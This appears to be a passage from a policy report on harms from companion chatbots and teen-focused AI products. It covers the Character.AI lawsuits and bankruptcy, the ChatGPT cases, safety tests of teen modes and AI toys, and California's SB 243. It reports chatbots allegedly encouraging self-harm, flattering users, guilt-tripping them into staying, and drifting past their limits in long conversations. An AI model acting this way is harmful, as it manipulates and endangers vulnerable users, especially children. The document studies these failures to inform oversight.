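The order against Fable 5 was about what an unusually strong model might help someone do to other people. With companion chatbots, families and state governments allege that the products, some of them built on fairly weak models, harmed their own users. A regulator could look for that harm by testing the model if it came from the model's power, but tests for dangerous abilities would miss it if it came from how a company designed and sold the product. Character.AI has one of the longest public records of any companion app, but very little of it consists of court findings.

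### Character.AI from launch to lawsuit

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, engineers who had worked on Google's conversational model LaMDA, founded Character Technologies in 2021. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the company opened Character.AI to the public on the web in September 2022 and released phone apps in May 2023. It built its own model, so at first it made both the model and the product.

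Its users, however, wrote many of the personas. A user gave a character a name, a description and some sample dialogue, and the model predicted what that character would say next. By August 2025 the app reportedly had more than 100 million characters, including cartoon figures, celebrities and self-described therapists. The company did not have to decide which characters should exist. It designed the platform, deciding who could join, what the filters blocked, what a character could claim to be, and how hard to try to bring people back.

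Sewell Setzer III started using the app in April 2023, shortly after turning 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, filed the *Garcia* lawsuit against the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that Sewell had become obsessed with a character based on *Game of Thrones*, and that his mental health declined severely soon after he began using the app. According to Law360, she also claimed that the program misrepresented itself as a real person and even a lover. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also criticised the app's memory, which she said captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

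In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the lawsuit go ahead. The companies had argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred it. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech. The free-speech group FIRE thinks she reached that conclusion after only a cursory analysis (FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*).

Conway also ruled that the app counts as a product under liability law, but only for claims about defects in the app, not "ideas or expressions within the app". That covers a complaint about a missing age check but not one about a character's cruel opinion. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. This reasoning is consistent with the design explanation, but it is not a finding of fact.

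Garcia's own lawyers described the ruling differently, writing in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the core issue was whether the language model behind the characters was a defective product. A company can add a missing age check to an app without changing the model, but fixing a defect in the model means changing the model itself. Conway's wording on what counts as a product supports the narrower reading, because it refers to the app.

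### Age limits, settlements and Kentucky's complaint

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters by November 25 (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots*, 2025). The company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were more conservative than its peers' (quoted in Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The restriction changed who could use the product but left the adult version mostly unchanged.

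Kentucky alleges that the limit did not work well. It says children could still get in by entering a false birth date, and those who gave their real age could use a feature called Stories, which included romantic and violent plots.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families (Fortune, 2026). The settlements ended the cases before trial, so no court decided whether the app caused a death, whether its design was defective or whether Google shared the blame. Companies settle both strong and weak claims, so these agreements are poor evidence on any of those questions.

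Kentucky sued Character.AI the same week. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first chatbot-harm case brought by a state. The state calls the app "defective and unreasonably dangerous" and objects to weak age checks, missing parental controls and poor filtering. It also alleges that the company designed its characters to create emotional bonds.

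In October 2026 Kentucky disclosed previously blacked-out passages. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes conversations from 2025 in which one chatbot allegedly told a user worried about their weight to starve, and another allegedly encouraged a user who mentioned self-harm. The state says that some of the users were children but does not give ages for these examples. Oberoi tried the app and could not reproduce the behaviour, but this is weak evidence either way because the company had added safeguards by then and chatbots rarely answer twice in the same words.

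If the allegations are true, the chatbots needed very little ability to do this. Insulting someone about their weight takes no expertise, and models could write fluent, emotional dialogue years before they could find flaws in Windows.

### The bankruptcy and the safeguards

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational "headwinds". But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relaying Koebler's figures, reports that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. The collapse therefore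 doesn't show that lawsuits alone can drive a harmful product off the market.

To cut costs, the company stopped developing its own models and switched to open-weight models released by others, which it trained further. This bears directly on where the harm came from, because the app kept its characters and customers while the underlying model changed.

Replacing the model was in principle a natural experiment. If the harm came mainly from something peculiar to the original model, the replacement should have changed how often harmful conversations occurred. Nobody has published a before-and-after comparison, and one would be hard to interpret because the company changed its age limits and filters in the same period. But the replacement does show a weakness in overseeing only the model. Officials who had examined the original would have learned little about the model users talked to later.

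Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to attach protections to any sale. They pointed out that the company had restricted minors' access voluntarily and that a buyer could reverse the restrictions (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). The states' investigation had identified potential, not proven, violations of consumer and privacy law. Rijo reported in November that the draft contract contained none of the nine conditions the states wanted (*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026)).

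By late November the coalition had grown to 42 members. They objected to the sale of chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the records also include risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. The company running the product therefore had evidence, which no test of the model could have supplied, about which users might be in trouble.

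Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs, a company formed the day before, as the leading bidder. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that a judge made Character.AI name Octave Advisors as the investment firm behind the bidder. Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney separately bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that no under-18 accounts or their data will go to the buyer, and that the buyer is committed to the existing safety standards. In early December, the court had not yet approved the sale, and a hearing was set for December 7 and 8.

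Excluding those accounts protects only the children who gave their real age, because the accounts of children who claimed to be adults would still pass to the new owner. A commitment to keep standards is also much weaker than a legal duty to keep them. If the law had made the age limit compulsory for whoever runs the app, the buyer's obligation would have been clear before the auction.

### Replika and Meta

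Sudden restrictions can also hurt people. In February 2023, soon after Italy's data-protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, the app's maker removed erotic role-play for customers who had come to treat their chatbots as partners. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, by Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas and colleagues, reports that many users felt their companion had become someone else, and some mourned it. The maker soon restored the feature for existing customers. Fortune reports that lawyers for the families suing Character.AI raised a similar concern, that its age limit would abruptly cut off young users who had become dependent on the chatbots. This concern is a reason to plan how children leave the app, though not a reason to let them stay.

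Meta's written policy permitted some of its chatbots' troubling behaviour. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal standards had allowed the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistakes and removed them. An inspector could have tested Meta's model without learning that staff had approved such a rule, but a request for the company's internal standards would have revealed it. Meta later announced controls that let parents block its AI characters and see which topics their teenagers discuss with them, according to Nolan (2025).

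### What studies of users can show

In a 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, 72 percent of American teenagers had tried AI companions, and over half used them regularly. Surveys like this measure how many people are exposed to a risk, but provide little evidence of how the exposure affects them.

For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom also donated their chats. People who used the app mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used it heavily, disclosed a lot about themselves and had little support from other people. But people with fewer close relationships were also more likely to seek companionship from the app. A one-time survey can't show whether the app makes people unhappy, unhappy people choose the app, or something else, such as a bereavement, causes both.

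A randomised trial can give better evidence because chance, rather than mood, decides who gets which chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks. Some typed, some talked to a neutral voice and some to a more engaging one. The researchers also varied whether people discussed personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked.

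The assigned differences had modest and mixed effects. Personal topics made people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversation did, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The voice versions seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that advantage shrank among heavy users. Most consistently, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so this finding has the same weakness as a survey. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the trial also can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

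The strongest evidence on design concerns only what a companion does when the user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and two colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In roughly 40 percent of them, the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving, for instance by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. One of the six, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

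The researchers then ran experiments with 3,300 American adults. Some chatbots used these tactics, and others simply said goodbye. The tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and some of the tactics made them more inclined to quit the app.

This is good evidence that a design choice changes behaviour, and Flourish suggests that companies can choose a different design. But 14 times was the largest effect, and the outcome was a few more messages in a single session, not dependence or self-harm. None of these experiments involved children, and it would be unethical to randomly assign vulnerable teenagers to a manipulative companion. Evidence about the most serious harms will probably keep coming from court records, users' chat logs and studies that follow people over time.

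### ChatGPT and the limits of the design explanation

OpenAI did not sell ChatGPT as a companion, but it faces many claims similar to those against companion apps. This suggests that a romantic persona and a lonely audience do not fully explain these cases.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to their complaint, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and over several months came to confide in it about suicide. The Raines allege that it validated his thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. ChatGPT could have given both the harmful replies and the referrals, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then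 continue a harmful conversation.

State governments followed, with Florida suing OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states filing separate lawsuits on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. They also cite the models' sycophancy (their tendency to flatter and agree) and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI wanted to increase engagement and make users dependent. Four individuals who say ChatGPT harmed them, or their representatives, sued on the same day. The claims in all of these lawsuits are allegations.

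The lawsuits can't show how often ChatGPT makes someone worse. It has so many users that some would be in crisis whatever the product did. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that came to

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people.

Many of these users may have been in distress before they opened the app, and ChatGPT may have helped some. A product with so many vulnerable users could produce many tragic cases even if it helped more people than it harmed. That would not excuse a defect that made particular conversations worse.

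Of the allegations in the complaints, sycophancy has the best independent evidence, because OpenAI has admitted a serious instance of it. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI explained that it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check.

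This complicates the choice between a model's power and a product's design. The flattery came from a decision about training and was part of the model's weights, not from a persona or an advertisement. Greater ability did not cause it either, since withdrawing the update left ChatGPT about as capable as before. OpenAI also reported in October 2025 that further training had reduced unsatisfactory answers in mental-health conversations by 65 to 80 percent. A developer can evidently make the same model much better or worse for a distressed user without noticeably changing its abilities.

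"Design" therefore has to include how the developer trains a model to treat people, as well as what the product's maker adds afterwards. The design explanation then fits both ChatGPT and Character.AI reasonably well, whereas it would fit only Character.AI if "design" meant just companion personas and romantic role-play.

A model's capability still matters somewhat. A more capable model may remember more about a user, argue more persuasively and answer dangerous questions more accurately. It may also be better at noticing distress. Capability increases the effects of both good and bad design, so a regulator can't infer from a model's test scores whether it will help or harm a lonely teenager.

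The states' complaints against OpenAI also show that one explanation does not cover all AI harms. They also cite the break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A break-in by agents depends heavily on the models' skill, and an age check or gentler persona would not have prevented this one.

### Google's disputed responsibility

When training shapes the harm, the company that trained the model has some responsibility for it. OpenAI both trained the model and ran the app. With Character.AI, the families and Google disagreed about how far responsibility extended beyond the company that ran the app.

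*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2025) explains that Garcia's component claim rested on allegations that Google helped build the model and fit it into the app. The order of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) also describes alleged financial ties. Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares, in exchange for computing power. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its model, and Google rehired the two founders.

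Google denied making any part of the app and called the two companies "entirely separate", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). The settlement left the dispute unresolved.

Kentucky, which did not sue Google, uses the same history for a nearly opposite purpose. In its complaint, the state portrays Google as a cautious company that refused to release LaMDA because of safety concerns, and the founders as ignoring that warning. It quotes Shazeer saying in 2023 that he wanted to build the product and "launch as fast as we can". The chronology is a little confused, because the state describes the founders as leaving Google after a public controversy over LaMDA in June 2022 but dates their new company to 2021. The controversy still came before Character.AI's public launch in September 2022, so it could support a claim that the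 founders knew the risks when they released the app.

Some of Google's alleged connections are much better grounds for responsibility than others. The $2.7 billion deal came about six months after Sewell Setzer's death, so it can't have contributed to the design of the app he used. Having once employed the founders is also a weak ground, because engineers routinely carry ideas from job to job. Helping to fit a model into the app would be a strong ground, if Garcia could have proved it. Supplying computing power falls in between, because it made the product possible but gave Google no obvious say over what the characters were like or who could talk to them.

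Responsibility should mostly follow control over the behaviour that caused the harm. Character Technologies controlled the age checks, the filters and the model, so it had the main duties. Once it switched to open-weight models, their developers had even less contact with the app than Google had. But if a developer had knowingly released a model that tended to encourage dependence, every companion app built on that model could have the same problem. The developer could reasonably be required to test for that tendency and disclose the results, though the app's maker would still have to decide whether children should use the app.

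### Which rules would have covered these products

A compute threshold would have been a poor way to find these harms. Google reported that training LaMDA took about 3.55 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly one twenty-eighth of the EU's 10^25 line for systemic risk. Character.AI launched its own model only months after Google published that figure, and a model of similar size would have been enough to run its service. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training compute exceeded the EU's line, so a threshold could have brought OpenAI under supervision. But neither the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic nor its withdrawal moved the model across any threshold.

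A rule that applied only to products labelled as companions would have failed in a different way. It would have covered Character.AI, but only until the company relabelled the app as entertainment, which is how it described itself in its bankruptcy filing. It would have missed ChatGPT, which Adam Raine first used for schoolwork, and probably Meta's assistants, which are part of much larger social apps. It would also miss the homework tutor, even if a lonely 12-year-old talked to it every evening about things other than schoolwork. To cover all of these, lawmakers would have to base the rule on what a product does with its users over weeks of conversation, which is harder to write into a statute such as California's SB 243 than a label or a number.

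## Whether products narrowed for young people keep their limits in ordinary use

Few teenagers try to jailbreak a homework helper, so attacks by experts reveal little about how it will respond to a typical teenager. Several groups have tested products by using them roughly as a young person might, including ChatGPT for Teens, therapy apps, a children's mode of the chatbot Grok, and talking toys.

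### A mode, not a separate model

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in it if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The estimate uses signals such as the topics users discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long their account has existed. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the software can be wrong.

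Torney and Radesky point out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that ChatGPT for Teens is a mode of ChatGPT, not a separate app like YouTube Kids. It also has no separate model. OpenAI switches on a collection of prompts, classifiers, settings and interface features for a teenager's account.

Some of these features limit what ChatGPT will discuss or act out. It should take extra care with graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges and extreme beauty standards, and refuse sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Other rules limit how it talks. It shouldn't use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. For schoolwork, Study Mode gives hints and questions before answers, much as the invented tutor's system prompt requires.

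Parents who link their account to their child's can set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and Study Hours, when new chats start in Study Mode. They can't read the chats, but OpenAI promises to alert them in some high-risk situations, such as a conversation about suicide.

### What changed after the launch

The advocacy group Common Sense Media had already tested ChatGPT's teen accounts in July and early August. Its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, repeated the tests between August 25 and September 28 and published the comparison in October in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers used accounts registered to people aged 13 to 17, some linked to a parent's account, and sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the launch. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it.

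The most careful part of the assessment concerned mental health. Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 prompts and decided that 201 called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. Testers sent these prompts from 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the launch.

| What ChatGPT's answer did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
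| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the cases that needed a resource, only slightly more than before. The difference is about six prompts and may be due to chance, since a chatbot's answers can vary that much from one run to the next.

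The fall in hotline referrals is larger and harder to dismiss. The share of answers naming a hotline fell from 63 to 3 percent for depression prompts and from 88 to 77 percent for prompts about suicide and self-harm, where a hotline matters most. It rose from 4 to 58 percent for substance use prompts. ChatGPT also offered unneeded crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD.

The teen mode may not have caused these changes. The institute concedes that OpenAI could have altered the underlying model between July and September, which would also have affected the answers. Outsiders can't separate the two effects, so a regulator trying to find the cause would need OpenAI's records of which model was running when.

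Some limits held well. ChatGPT refused every prompt that asked for romantic or sexual role-play, before and after the launch, and it generally didn't give instructions for self-harm or extreme dieting. The institute's clinicians judged much of its crisis advice to be sound. But its refusals depended on recognising what the user was doing. When a tester simply asked "Are you cheating on me?", ChatGPT answered as a partner would. In another test, it declined to act out a scene with a gun, then started the scene in its next sentence.

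OpenAI's rules about ChatGPT's manner seem to have had the least effect. The institute ran 168 prompts about growing up and relationships, and most of the answers changed little after the launch. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied both before and after the launch, "You don't have to stop talking to me." A classifier can spot a request for explicit role-play fairly easily, but a friendly chat that slowly encourages dependence may not contain any sentence that looks like a violation.

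Some lapses came from the app built around the model. The app asked a tester to rate it in the App Store an hour into a conversation about disordered eating. Reminders to take a break appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in very long chats. Testers who spent three hours moving between shorter chats never saw one.

### Parental alerts and age estimates

The Youth AI Safety Institute criticised the parental alerts most strongly. Its testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and played teenagers in crisis in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation included an explicit disclosure of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent's account received an alert.

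In its other tests, which lasted weeks, the institute received four alerts. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and two came after the launch, within an hour after testers raised the subject. The institute infers that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations, not on how serious any one conversation is.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Two accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. OpenAI added this requirement to its help page after raising it with the institute. The institute says some of its new accounts had been linked for longer than that.

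OpenAI's explanation deserves more weight than the institute gives it. The accounts that produced alerts had probably been linked for much longer than the new ones, so linking time, rather than account history, may explain the alerts. One alert also dates from August 28, three days into the second round of tests, which is evidence against a need for weeks of history unless the testers had used that account earlier. But a linking delay can't explain why accounts linked for more than three hours produced no alerts, and the institute doesn't say how many of those there were. Even if OpenAI is right, a worried parent who links the accounts tonight will get no alerts for the next three hours.

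The institute's test of age estimation has a similar weakness, because it may have been too short. Testers registered as 19-year-olds, then over seven days sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects like puberty, school lockers and middle-school homework. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts into the teen mode. Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reports OpenAI's reply that it deliberately waits for several signals and can take two weeks, with some added protection for users in the meantime. The test therefore shows that a child who gives a false birth date can spend at least a week in the adult product after admitting to being 13, but not that the system would have failed given more time.

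The dispute is partly about what a limit is supposed to do. A teenager can leave Study Mode during Study Hours by deleting the tag "@study" from the message box. When testers did this, ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it. OpenAI told Fried that this is intentional because it wanted Study Hours to be flexible. Its help page accurately describes Study Hours as a choice about how new chats start, but a parent who reads only the announcement could easily expect Study Mode to be locked on.

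The homework reminder is harder to defend. With Study Mode off, it appeared in 91 percent of the tests, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments, up from about 80 percent of them before the launch. Quiet Hours were stricter, although a teenager could get around them by changing their phone's time zone.

### Therapy apps, and a mode for children that did little

Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), an earlier test published in May, found a design that handled emergencies better. Researchers worked with psychiatrists at Stanford Medicine and had more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps, covering 13 conditions including anxiety, psychosis and eating disorders. But the apps, though built specifically for mental health, were often no safer than general chatbots. Wysa, one of the most popular, failed to recognise psychiatric emergencies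 and had no staff who could step in.

Two others, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores during the tests, leaving more than 3 million users without warning or a referral to other care, a risk that no test of an app's answers would have revealed.

The remaining two, Alongside and Sonar, are offered through schools and combine the AI with trained staff. When testers simulated a crisis, a person was on the phone with the test account's guardian within 15 minutes. This design can therefore protect a user even when the chatbot responds poorly, but only if something detects the crisis and alerts the staff.

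This approach would be hard to copy in ChatGPT because many of its teenage users have no linked parent, whereas a school can usually supply a guardian's phone number. ChatGPT also operates at a much larger scale, and more than a million of its users may show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week.

Contacting a parent can also make things worse. One of the teenagers the testers invented for the alert experiment lived with an abusive father and wrote that she would be in danger if ChatGPT contacted him. A trained staff member might notice this and call someone else, but OpenAI's alerts go to whichever parent has linked an account.

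Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, did badly on simpler matters. In January, Common Sense Media (2026) reported that Grok produced sexually violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas even in Kids Mode. It also did little to identify teenagers, who could reach the full adult version, including companions designed for erotic role-play. The testers used different prompts for ChatGPT, so the two can't be ranked exactly. Still, ChatGPT's refusals of sexual role-play suggest that a general chatbot can keep at least that limit, and that the failure in Kids Mode was avoidable.

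### AI toys and the effect of long conversations

Some toymakers, like the invented tutor firm, rent a general-purpose model and sell a product for children. In November 2025, Murray, Cross and colleagues tested three such toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group (*Trouble in Toyland 2025*). A fourth couldn't stay online. One of the three was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default.

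In short exchanges, Kumma tended to give a little information about an adult subject and then change the topic. In conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour, it discussed sex explicitly and brought up sexual practices the testers hadn't mentioned. It also told them where to find knives and pills. FoloToy lets users choose a different model, and when the testers switched to one from the French company Mistral, the bear explained step by step how to light a match. Kumma's failures therefore didn't all come from one developer's model.

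The other two toys kept their limits better. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket with no connection to xAI's chatbot, refused to talk about weapons even during a long game about Norse warriors. The rocket seems to rely partly on OpenAI's technology too, so the toymaker's own restrictions probably account for some of the difference. Miko 3, a small robot, remembered almost nothing from one prompt to the next, which made it a duller companion but also meant that a long conversation could do little to weaken its limits.

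Memory can affect whether limits hold because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. The system prompt makes up most of that text at first, but after an hour it may be only a small part, and the model's earlier replies have become examples of what it will discuss. If the user approaches a forbidden subject gradually, each message is only slightly bolder than the last. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, as quoted by Murray and colleagues, that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

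A related problem can appear much sooner. Even the strongest system in the *RoleBreak* tests lost its persona at about the tenth turn. Losing a persona is less serious than giving a child sexual advice, but in both cases the model drifts from its instructions. Lei and colleagues added reminders after each message, which kept one model on topic much better and gives some support to this explanation. In a toy, such reminders might also block some legitimate answers.

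After the PIRG tests, OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access for violating its policies, according to Michigan Public (2025). FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys and changed the bear, Kumma, after a safety audit, Combs (2025) reports. When PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Limits that weaken over a long conversation can evidently be made much stronger, though the improvement could have come from FoloToy's filters or from a different model.

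Two other toys, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers in the 2026 tests, and their filters became less reliable as the conversations continued. Alilo markets the bunny for children as young as three. The company had promised a rigorous review after PIRG found similar problems the year before.

OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy shows that the company supplying a model can act quickly against a product, without waiting for a regulator. But OpenAI acted only after outsiders found the problem. da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* describes a March 2026 PIRG report that found more than 20 toys running on OpenAI's technology. Major AI companies asked toy developers for little more than an email address and a credit card before giving them access.

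Shops have had more effect lately. Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys PIRG had criticised. Ulanoff (2026) reports in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* that by December 3, Amazon was removing many other AI toys and introducing stricter safety checks. Child-safety groups had complained that many Amazon listings promoted toys for three-year-olds but gave the age range as 16 to 18. A regulator who relied on the stated age range could have treated those toys as products for older teenagers.

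### From failed tests to rates of harm

In separate toy tests, Common Sense Media (2026) found that 27 percent of the toys' outputs were not appropriate for children. The toys were answering testers' prompts, and a child who mostly asks about dinosaurs may get a much lower share of bad answers. Murray and colleagues concede that children are unlikely to use the sexual term that triggered Kumma's inappropriate answers. But adults posing as children may not think of everything a child would ask, and few testers use a toy every day for months.

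A rough calculation shows what is missing from the ChatGPT results. The share of teenagers harmed by a missed crisis referral depends on three things: how many disclose a crisis, how often ChatGPT fails to offer a resource, and how often that failure changes what happens to them. The Youth AI Safety Institute measured only the second. In its tests, 12 percent of the answers to suicide and self-harm prompts that called for a resource offered none. OpenAI's estimate for the first, from 2025, was 0.15 percent of weekly users. Together these give

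0.0015 × 0.12 = 0.00018,

or about 18 in every 100,000 users each week. The figure assumes that teenagers are like other users and write like the testers, and either assumption could be badly wrong. It also counts missed referrals, not injuries, and nobody has a good estimate of how many of those lead to harm.

OpenAI has better data but has not published enough of it for outsiders to check. It told Fried that its larger-scale figures showed ChatGPT displaying hotlines to users under 18 more often during the period the institute studied. That could mean that ChatGPT was recognising crises better, that more teenagers were in trouble, or that ChatGPT was offering more hotlines to people who didn't need them, as it did with the ADHD prompts.

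A sceptic could suspect the assessor, Common Sense Media, of bias in either direction, because it campaigns for stronger protection of children and, according to ABC News, also takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. Its "unacceptable" rating doesn't mean that the teen mode made ChatGPT more dangerous, since the rating isn't an average of the results and crisis referrals had also fallen short of the institute's 95 percent standard before the launch. The detailed results are more useful than the rating because the institute published them with its method and OpenAI's objection about linked accounts.

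## Whether a law can define a restricted product

A law has to define which products it covers before a regulator can enforce the limits of products like ChatGPT for Teens. If it sets lighter rules for narrower products, it also has to specify how narrow they must be to qualify. California has tried to do both since January 2026 with SB 243, its law on companion chatbots.

### California's SB 243

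The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like answers and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. The definition doesn't mention advertising or training compute. The duties fall on the "operator", which is whoever makes the chatbot platform available to people in California. The homework-tutor firm could therefore be an operator, while a developer that only rents it a model probably isn't.

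An operator must:

- say clearly that the chatbot is an AI, if a reasonable person might take it for a human
- have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service
- tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to an AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct
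- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

From July 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that describes their protocols and gives the number of crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year. The law forbids them to include anything else, so the office won't learn how many users a product has or how many crises it missed. A low count could mean that few users were in crisis or that the chatbot failed to detect those who were.

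Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this provision has drawn attention because the claims could be large. Their size depends partly on whether each missed break reminder counts as a separate violation, which the law doesn't specify.

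The law exempts bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, internal research, technical assistance or certain productivity tasks. It also exempts stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response. A video game bot is exempt if it can reply only about the game and "cannot discuss" mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on other unrelated topics. An earlier version of the bill exempted only customer-service bots, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

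### What "cannot discuss" could mean

Suppose a blacksmith in a fantasy game sells swords and chats with players, and runs on a rented general-purpose model. The model can discuss self-harm, and the law doesn't define "cannot".

On the weakest reading, the blacksmith "cannot" discuss other subjects if the game's maker has instructed it not to. Any maker could meet that standard in an afternoon by editing the system prompt. But Lei and colleagues showed that a model with such instructions can still answer nearly all disguised off-topic questions, so it would be odd to say that such a bot "cannot" discuss other subjects.

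On the strictest reading, no input could make the blacksmith discuss self-harm. Filtering the model's training data won't achieve this, because despair is common in ordinary fiction. The maker could instead have the model choose among 500 lines written by people, much like the system that can answer only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". This would prevent the blacksmith from discussing self-harm, but also from holding the open conversation for which the maker probably wanted a language model.

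Between these is the reading that the blacksmith doesn't discuss self-harm when people test it. Someone then has to decide how much testing is enough. If testers hold *n* conversations and see no lapse, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below

3 / *n*.

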